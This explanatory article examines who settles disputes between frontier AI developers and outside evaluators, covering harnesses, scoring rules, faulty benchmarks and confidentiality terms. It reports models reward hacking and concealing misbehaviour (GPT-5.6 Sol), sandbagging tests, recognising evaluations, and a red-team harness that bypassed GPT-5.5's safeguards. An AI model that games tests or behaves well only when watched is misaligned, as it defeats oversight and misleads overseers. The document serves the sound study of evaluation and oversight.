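# Who settles disputes over third-party evaluations of frontier AI models

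## What is a third-party evaluation, and what would it mean to settle a dispute about one?

A third-party evaluation of an AI model is either a test of the model by an organisation outside the company that built it, or an outside review of the company's own tests. Most of this work concerns frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it trails the best available performance by at most a year, so a model loses that status as newer ones overtake it. Developers of frontier models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. External evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and private organisations, such as METR, which studies how far models can work on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is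 scheming.

Developers sometimes reject an external evaluator's findings, and no institution is generally accepted as the one to decide who is right. It isn't obvious what question such an institution would decide, because a dispute over a test score can be about whether the test was run properly, whether it was the right test, whether the model endangers the public, or whether the company should be free to release it.

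### From a set of tasks to a headline number

An evaluation starts with a purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide advises them to write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure before they run anything. The measure should be specific, such as "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "intelligence". Testers then choose tasks that fit the purpose and the measure. These may be exam questions with fixed answers. Frontier models now also work as agents, which use tools and act over many steps, so a task may also be to break into a simulated computer network.

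To attempt such a task, the model needs software around it: prompts, tools, a memory, rules for retrying after a mistake, and a budget. Evaluators call this the harness, and it can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that may finish a task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never completes it in a simpler one. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the largest budget the institute tried, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

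Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out the model's strongest performance. The evaluator adjusts prompts and settings, checks the results, and adjusts again. This risks tuning the set-up to the same questions that will produce the final score. The International Network therefore suggests using two to five items for first experiments and 70–80% of the items for tuning, and holding back the remaining 20–30% until the final run. It offers the percentages as a rule of thumb.

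The scoring rule then defines what counts as a success, a failure or an invalid attempt. Suppose a model solves a task one time in five. If each attempt is scored separately, it scores 20%. If it needs at least one success in ten independent attempts, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying.

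Scorers also have to decide how to treat cheating. METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. It first estimated roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, which evaluators call reward hacking. When METR disallowed those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI cites the case as a reason to report such adjustments openly, and lists other hazards that belong in a report. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, which inflates its score. It may refuse a task, or the task may be impossible because a file is missing, and either lowers its score. It may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which is called sandbagging.

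Readers usually see the result of an evaluation as one number. That number will change a little if the evaluator runs the same test again, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because of factors such as how a provider's servers batch requests. Evaluators are therefore usually advised to repeat each task, report a margin of error and keep the full logs.

### Testing the model and reviewing the developer's tests

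An outside test and an outside review produce different kinds of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes both in its report on third-party assessments. In an outside test, the evaluator tests the model with its own tasks and methods, or attacks the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. In an outside review, the evaluator examines the developer's existing work. It may re-run the developer's tests, check whether their design could measure what the developer says they measure, or examine the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe. The pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes is an example of the first kind, and METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is an example of the second.

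An evaluator who ran the test has the logs and can defend the result. A reviewer working from documents depends on what the developer wrote down, and the Forum concedes that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may not match how it operates. Even evaluators who run their own tests seldom control the conditions. According to Brundage and colleagues, most get the same access as any paying customer, and developers who grant more do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

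### What hangs on the result

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets thresholds for them. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, for example by giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, the framework requires safeguards and a further judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A score near a threshold can therefore delay a release.

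Law is also beginning to apply to these tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is not an artefact of a faulty test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Brundage and colleagues consider that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover some of the same risks, and they expect insurers and government buyers to rely on outside assessments too. Evaluations can also affect reputations, even where no law applies.

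A developer's incentives vary by test. A high score on a coding benchmark that customers read helps sell the product, while a high score on a test of dangerous capability can bring expensive safeguards and bad headlines. Some abilities are both commercially useful and dangerous, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help people patch them or exploit them. OpenAI, writing as a developer, holds that avoidable weakness in elicitation is a measurement failure. Applied consistently, that principle raises scores on both kinds of test, so it is worth watching whether a developer complains about weak harnesses in both cases or only in one. Evaluators also face pressure because they depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

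### Two kitchen scales

Metrology is the science of measurement. Clinical chemistry measures substances in blood and other samples from patients. Both fields have long dealt with competent laboratories reporting different numbers for the same thing while a shipment or a patient's treatment is on hold. They have built institutions to handle such cases and developed a vocabulary that AI evaluation mostly lacks.

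Suppose two kitchen scales show 500 g and 520 g for the same bag of flour. As Bell (1999) explains in *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*, when two measurements disagree, you still may not know which is wrong. Weighing the bag ten more times on the second scale will average out random variation in its readings, but it won't help if the scale reads 20 g heavy every time. A consistent error like this, once estimated, is called the scale's *bias*. Estimating it requires something outside the scale, such as a brass weight of known mass.

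The two scales' readings may be consistent. No measurement is exact, and a complete result includes its *measurement uncertainty*, which is a range and a level of confidence that the true value lies inside it. If each scale is good to ±15 g at 95% confidence, the ranges run from 485 to 515 g and from 505 to 535 g, so a 510 g bag would fit both. Laboratories can report ranges that are too narrow. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the field's official dictionary, suggests this as one reason so many results for the same quantity fail to match.

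You also have to decide what you want to weigh: the flour with or without its bag, and as sold or dried. Metrologists call the quantity you intend to measure the *measurand*, and they want it described exactly enough that two laboratories would measure the same thing. The JCGM's entry *2.3 measurand*, in its official dictionary, gives the example of a steel rod whose specified length is its length at 20 °C. If you measure the rod in a room at 23 °C, you have measured a different quantity, though you can correct for the difference because the expansion of steel is well understood.

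Some measurands are defined by the procedure used to measure them. *Terminology in Analytical Measurement* (Barwick, 2023) gives the example of lead in the paint on a toy. The European safety standard concerns the lead released by a specified treatment, and a different solvent, time or temperature would probably release a different amount. Such results are still good enough for comparisons and decisions if everyone strictly follows the agreed procedure. An AI score looks much more like the lead than like the steel rod, because the score changes with the harness and nobody has a formula for converting scores between harnesses.

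*Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure the same item by the same method. Some metrologists also use the word when the methods differ, so Barwick insists that people state the conditions. You could compare the scales in every house on a street by weighing the same packet of flour on each, but to grade the readings you would have to decide what mass to treat as correct. That mass is the *assigned value*. It might come from a certificate, a more experienced laboratory or the pooled results of earlier rounds.

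When chemistry cannot define what is being measured, laboratories sometimes measure against an agreed object instead. They express the activity of Factor VIII, a protein that helps blood to clot, in units based on a batch of reference material approved by the World Health Organization. Each ampoule has an assigned value of 9.4 units, and makers of test kits calibrate against it. No frontier model has a certified value for what it can do, and unlike an ampoule, a model on a company's servers can change between tests.

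### What there is to decide

In a hypothetical case, an external evaluator reports that a model broke into 12 of 20 simulated networks. The developer had tested it on the same networks and found that it broke into 5. An adjudicator, meaning any person or body with authority to settle the dispute, could face four separate questions.

A dispute may be about whether each side ran its test correctly. For example, the evaluator may have had an earlier version of the model, or left a file of passwords where the model could find it. Checking the logs and carefully re-running the test can often settle the question. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a re-run may need a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get.

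Some disputes are about whether the method suited the claim. Suppose both sides made no mistakes, but the evaluator allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and the developer allowed 10 million. Repeating the tests would only confirm both results, so settling the dispute depends on what claim each result is meant to support. According to OpenAI, a claim about the most a model can do calls for the strongest credible harness and a realistic budget, a claim that one model outperforms another calls for equal conditions, and a claim that safeguards hold calls for the strongest credible attack. If the developer had claimed that its model lacks the ability to break into networks, a result of 5 on a small budget would be poor support. Laboratory scientists make a related distinction. Barwick explains that verification shows that something meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that those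 requirements were adequate for the intended use.

A dispute may be about what the result means for risk. Tests on twelve simulated networks may be strong evidence about attacks on a real hospital or very weak evidence, depending on how well the simulations were defended and what help a human attacker would need anyway. Judging this takes knowledge of hacking more than of testing, and two honest experts could read the same logs and disagree.

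Settling a dispute can include deciding what must happen next. The evaluator might have to correct its report, or the developer might have to add safeguards or delay the release. This decision can't be made by measurement, so someone needs the authority to make it, and that authority has to come from a contract, a company's own commitments or the law.

That authority can take several forms. The dispute centre at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, offers the first three procedures below, and the state runs the others.

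- Mediation: a neutral person helps the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one, and the courts stay open to them.
- Expert determination: the parties refer a specific matter, such as a technical question, to one or more experts, whose answer binds them unless they have agreed otherwise.
- Arbitration: the parties submit the whole dispute to arbitrators they have chosen, for a final and enforceable decision that normally closes off the courts.
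- Regulatory decision: a public authority rules under powers that a statute gives it, whether or not the parties consent.
- Court review: judges examine a decision that somebody else has made, usually for its lawfulness and fairness and seldom by redoing the science.

Expert determination looks like the natural fit for deciding whether a test was run correctly, and perhaps whether the method suited the claim. Under WIPO's rules, both parties must agree to it, and neither can then withdraw alone. They can agree after a dispute has started, but by then one of them may refuse because the existing position suits it. It is therefore safer to include an expert determination clause in the contract that gives the evaluator access to the model. Those contracts are mostly confidential, and an outsider cannot tell whether any of them contains such a clause.

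## What do developers and evaluators disagree about?

An expert asked to settle a disputed result would first have to find out why the two numbers differ. In the cases on public record, the difference comes from the harness and budget, the version of the model, faults in the questions, the choice of tests, the scoring rule, or the model's ability to recognise a test. Several of these often apply at once, so the expert would also have to separate their effects.

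Developers and outside evaluators rarely argue openly. When their figures conflict, the developer usually either explains the gap or keeps its own figure without comment. Most documented disagreements therefore consist of two published numbers, and readers have to infer the developer's position from its own reports.

### How often the scores agree

On simple tests, evaluators mostly get scores close to those developers report. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes its own benchmark results, compared its scores with developers' for eight models, each from a different developer, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The widest gaps were for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (69.8% reported, 67% measured) and Mistral Large (48.6% reported, 51.3% measured). None of the eight differences was statistically significant,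 and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

The comparison could only have detected fairly large exaggerations. Epoch treated its own score as the true value, with a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the test would have flagged only overstatements of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average excess was under one point, which chance can easily explain. Epoch also acknowledges that the comparison would not reveal bias in its own method, and that other benchmarks may behave differently.

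Developers' and evaluators' scores sometimes differ even on GPQA. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. That model wasn't among the eight models because Epoch had picked each developer's best performer. Epoch attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify them, because people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompts.

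### Harness, budget and hosting

GPQA is multiple choice, so it leaves little room for disagreement about method. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Scores on agent tests depend much more on the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real code, changing only the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on another agent test differed by 23 percentage points depending on which programming interface connected the model to the harness.

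Some of these differences come from faulty hosting. Anyone can host an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters, and evaluators often rent access from a hosting company. Epoch ran the same open models through many of these companies and found answers cut off halfway, length limits lower than advertised, and one service that ran gpt-oss at the same reasoning effort regardless of the level requested. These problems were worst for new models, because hosts were still fixing bugs in the weeks when evaluators most wanted to publish. A developer could fairly reject a low score from a faulty host, and rerunning the evaluation on a reliable host would settle the dispute.

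Other disagreements remain even when an evaluation runs as intended. OpenAI argues that avoidably weak elicitation is a measurement failure. Its evidence comes partly from the UK AI Security Institute's budget experiment and partly from its own simulated networks, where GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier material so that the model kept what it needed during a long task. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. It also advises them on getting the strongest performance, and METR received a Codex set-up guide when it tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

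The case for the request is that customers and attackers will use Codex or something like it, so a bare harness tests a product that few people use. But Epoch points out that tailoring the harness to each model makes scores hard to compare and risks tuning the set-up to the test. Another objection is that an evaluator gives up some independence when it takes its method from the company under test. OpenAI concedes the point about comparison. It defends METR's use of a few shared harnesses and approves of METR's decision to re-test models after changing its infrastructure. The two sides still disagree about which claim a given score supports, but they can settle that in writing before anyone runs the test.

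In tests of safeguards, a developer may have the opposite complaint, that the evaluator tried too hard. Specialists at the UK institute used Codex to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness applied one bypass method throughout whole conversations and drew out prohibited material for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI accepts that tests of resistance to experts should include such attacks, but warns that too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. No measurement can show how much effort a real attacker would spend, but OpenAI's suggestion of reporting the expected cost of each success helps a little. If an attack works one time in fifty and each attempt costs $5, a success costs about $250, and readers can judge who would pay that.

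A more general remedy is to publish a curve instead of a single score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, plots performance against the amount of reasoning the model does. If developers and evaluators also plotted performance against budget, some results that seem to conflict would turn out to be points on the same curve.

### Which model, and which questions

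The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outside evaluator's involves OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of original and very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had created. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported on 18 April 2025 that it solved about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

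In a statement carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness, allowed more computation, or run a different set of problems (180 from November 2024, against the 290 that Epoch used). It did not accuse OpenAI of misreporting. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff said that OpenAI had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and general usefulness, so it could differ from the version demonstrated in December. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, gave this explanation some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation also found the released model significantly weaker than the preview.

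Elliot Glazer of Epoch pointed out that OpenAI's announcement gave two very different FrontierMath scores for o3, at most 10% and at least 25%, and did the same for the smaller o3-mini. Epoch's own tests gave 10% and 11%, close to the lower figures, so the measurements may not have conflicted. Glazer didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher scores, and was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model. The remaining complaint is that OpenAI led with a number from a set-up it had not described, using a model that customers could not buy.

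A neutral laboratory could not have rerun the December test without OpenAI, which was a party to the disagreement. Only OpenAI had the preview model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also owned the problems, having commissioned 300 of them, and could see the solutions to all but a planned holdout of 50. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. None of this is evidence that OpenAI misused the answers.

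A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 report that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. An evaluator's April score for "GPT-5.5" may therefore come from a slightly different model than the developer's July score.

The version of a model that is tested also includes its safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on turning software flaws into working attacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. TechInformed notes that the American models were tested with their system-level safeguards off, while their public versions have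 them on. The result is evidence of the models' underlying ability, but the two institutes did not measure which product would be more useful to a criminal. The estimate for Kimi K3 was also less certain than the others because it relied on this one benchmark.

### Faulty questions

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". If every error had made its problem impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. All scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked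 first on the new version, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

The faults consistently lowered scores, so comparisons between models remained largely valid, but claims about the level any model had reached did not. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly need the level, because safety frameworks depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, regardless of what its rivals can do. The audit also bears on o3's scores, because the 290 private problems Epoch used in 2025, plus ten public ones, match the size of the main set it later repaired. Both sides were probably quoting scores that were too low.

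In this case the test's owner found the errors and published them. A developer disputing a result would have more trouble finding errors, because evaluators keep good questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Only twelve FrontierMath problems are public. A company that suspects a private test is broken has to take the evaluator's word that it isn't, unless someone both sides trust is allowed to inspect the test. Once found, a fault can be easy to fix. If only the answer key was wrong, the evaluator can re-score the saved answers, but if a question was badly worded, the model has to attempt it again.

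Broken test environments cause smaller disagreements of the same sort. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the infrastructure. An evaluator who ran all 500 would have used a slightly different test.

### Which tests count

Developers and evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model because they chose different tests, even when the tests work and the settings are sensible. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model looked roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

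CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on nine benchmarks in five fields. It derived the eight-month figure from a larger set of results, covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models, using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and models the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI fitted these values to all the results at once and put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take about 28. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about three times in four.

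CAISI took precautions against the obvious objections. It hosted the model itself, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a configuration error. It had also committed to the benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of them were not public: a set of abstract puzzles, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

The gap between the models was wide in some fields and absent in others.

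| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32%, estimated from part of the test | 46% |

How far behind DeepSeek's model is overall depends on how much each field counts. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, so hacking counted as much as mathematics, where DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three of the tests it took. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that this undervalues mathematics. CAISI could reasonably answer that nearly every model now scores above 90% on those tests, so they no longer distinguish between strong models.

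DeepSeek does not appear to have answered CAISI in public, so its side of the case comes from its technical report. It could also point out that CAISI acknowledges scoring models lower on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators tend to, probably because of its harness and token budget. But every model worked under the same limits, so this is a better objection to the absolute scores than to the comparison. DeepSeek might also ask to inspect PortBench, which CAISI had built and not yet described in detail. The poor result on unseen tests could mean that DeepSeek reported the benchmarks on which its model did well, that the model had learned the public tests in training, or that the private tests measure a different skill. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

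A Chinese developer could also question CAISI's neutrality. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, said in connection with an earlier DeepSeek evaluation that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. DeepSeek might therefore want somebody else to settle disputes, although this mandate is not evidence that CAISI made errors, and the reproduced GPQA score is evidence that it was not careless.

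### What counts as a success

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three incompatible results from a single set of runs. The test measured the model's 50% time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR finds out how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the model works.

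METR uses software and manual checks to search the runs for cheating, and several reviewers then decide how to score the suspicious runs, which normally count as failures. Counting them as failures roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, and its estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on the scoring rule.

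| Treatment of attempts judged to be cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not endorse any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which left little data to constrain the far end of the curve. Counting those attempts as successes pushes the 50% point far beyond the range the tasks can measure, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

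Each rule has some merit. Counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense if the time horizon is supposed to show whether a model can do a long piece of work, because a shortcut avoids the work. But this can understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have managed the task honestly. Leaving the attempts out seems neutral, but models probably cheat more on tasks they find hard, which would make the remaining attempts too easy and the estimate too high. Counting them as successes is suited to measuring what the model can get done by any means. A security officer might care about that, but 270 hours would still be the wrong answer, because getting past the checks on a long task may take far less skill than doing the task.

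Developers and evaluators also need a shared definition of cheating. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. NIST has published a broader approach, which treats a solution as invalid if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator intended. This can apply even if the model broke no stated rule and could not have known better. The approach avoids arguments about what a model understood, but it gives the evaluator a great deal of discretion, because the evaluator is the authority on its own purpose. A developer would be safer if the evaluator had written that purpose down before the test.

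Repeating the same test would probably produce three numbers again. A changed test might do better, since METR believes the wording of the prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

OpenAI and METR did not dispute the result, but they reached different, though compatible, conclusions about risk. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. The OpenAI report places GPT-5.6 below High for AI self-improvement. METR stated only that it did not believe the model reached Critical, which does not confirm OpenAI's classification. Because its own measurement had failed, METR based this statement on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress.

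### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance. In the test, the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. It still scored 99.6% to 100%, which suggests that it wasn't holding back. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. It found none in the comparison runs. The scores may therefore only show how GPT-5.5 behaves when it suspects a test.

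The evidence from the next model is harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. It may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized them without mentioning them, and OpenAI's own report allows for both. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

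Competent people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because that suggests OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's reporter was less reassured, and thought that a finding of no serious misalignment was becoming hard to distinguish from successful lying. Rerunning the evaluation would not settle this disagreement. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the developer and the evaluator will get the same good result, but their agreement will be weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

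### What would settle each type

Depending on the source of their disagreement, developers and evaluators need a rerun of the evaluation, agreement on what the score should measure and under which rules, or a judgement from someone with relevant expertise.

| What the sides differ over | Documented case | What would settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hosting or settings | Open models on rented servers | A rerun on a sound set-up | Undisclosed prompts and settings |
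| Harness and budget | Simulated networks at 10 and 100 million tokens | A definition of the claim and the budget that fits it | Nobody knows how much a real attacker would spend |
| Version of the model | o3 on FrontierMath | A rerun on the original version | Only the developer has that version |
| Faulty questions | FrontierMath before June 2026 | Expert inspection, then re-scoring or a rerun | The questions are secret |
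| Choice and weight of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A definition of the capability and the weights | Each side prefers the tests that favour its conclusion |
| Scoring rule | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | A definition of success and of cheating, fixed in advance | Too few long tasks, even with an agreed rule |
| Awareness of the test | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | A judgement | A silent model may or may not have noticed |

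## Who has the last word today?

Most disputed evaluations end without anyone deciding who was right. A contract determines what the evaluator may publish, the developer decides whether to change anything, and a regulator can occasionally intervene afterwards. In the hypothetical case from earlier, the evaluator found that a model broke into 12 of 20 simulated networks, while the developer counted 5. Whether the public learns of the evaluator's count may depend on a confidentiality agreement that both sides signed before testing began.

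### What the contract allows

Evaluators who want more access than a paying customer gets usually have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which gives the developer some control over what they write. METR worked under such an agreement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon varied so much depending on how cheating was treated. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. Because this information was sensitive, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before METR published it.

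METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's reviewers would check for confidential material, not judge conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review, or make any other change it considered problematic. It could also publish anything that depended only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

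That right mattered because METR had relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge that the model fell short of the Critical threshold. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing its main conclusion about risk. OpenAI didn't do so, and METR published unflattering findings, including that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Still, an evaluator who hopes to test the next model may soften its wording without being asked, and readers would be unable to tell.

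METR's terms with companies varied by project. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's review of its risk report, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. It still had a veto in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a later report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept their conclusions. The pilot agreements for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies at once, gave those companies no right to approve the report.

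For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit before including it in its own report on the model. METR approved the final text. It had ten working days of access and ran only a few tests, relying mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

Money is another way for a developer to gain influence. METR did the Mythos 5.1 work under an unpaid agreement. It also took no payment for a longer assessment of Anthropic that autumn, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Free tokens cover a cost of testing rather than provide income, but an evaluator that can't afford to buy its own still depends on the developer.

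Evaluators have tried to make such terms more uniform. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in its AEF-1 standard. METR published its own approach to risk assessment on 14 October 2026. Under the terms METR has since applied, a developer may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the developer did so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Disclosing a redaction is a weaker remedy than having somebody else review it. Neither AEF-1 nor METR's approach binds a developer unless a contract adopts its terms.

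### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was a demanding test of those terms. METR wanted to find out how much faster the company was improving its models now that AI helped with the research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

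In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative to those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

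Readers can check some of the argument. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models, on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

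The rest of the evidence is harder to assess. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. A second expert might well have read that material differently, and Brinsa notes that METR's own team was not unanimous. METR acknowledges that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

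Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since publishing methods for faster AI research could add to the risk that METR was assessing. But Anthropic also profits from keeping those methods secret, and no outsider could overrule it if it redacted too much.

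The same project produced a direct disagreement about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Brinsa describes how close some of the figures were. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more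 informative than "less than two". The measurements are too uncertain to establish from a figure of 1.97 whether the true value is above or below 2, so somebody has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt.

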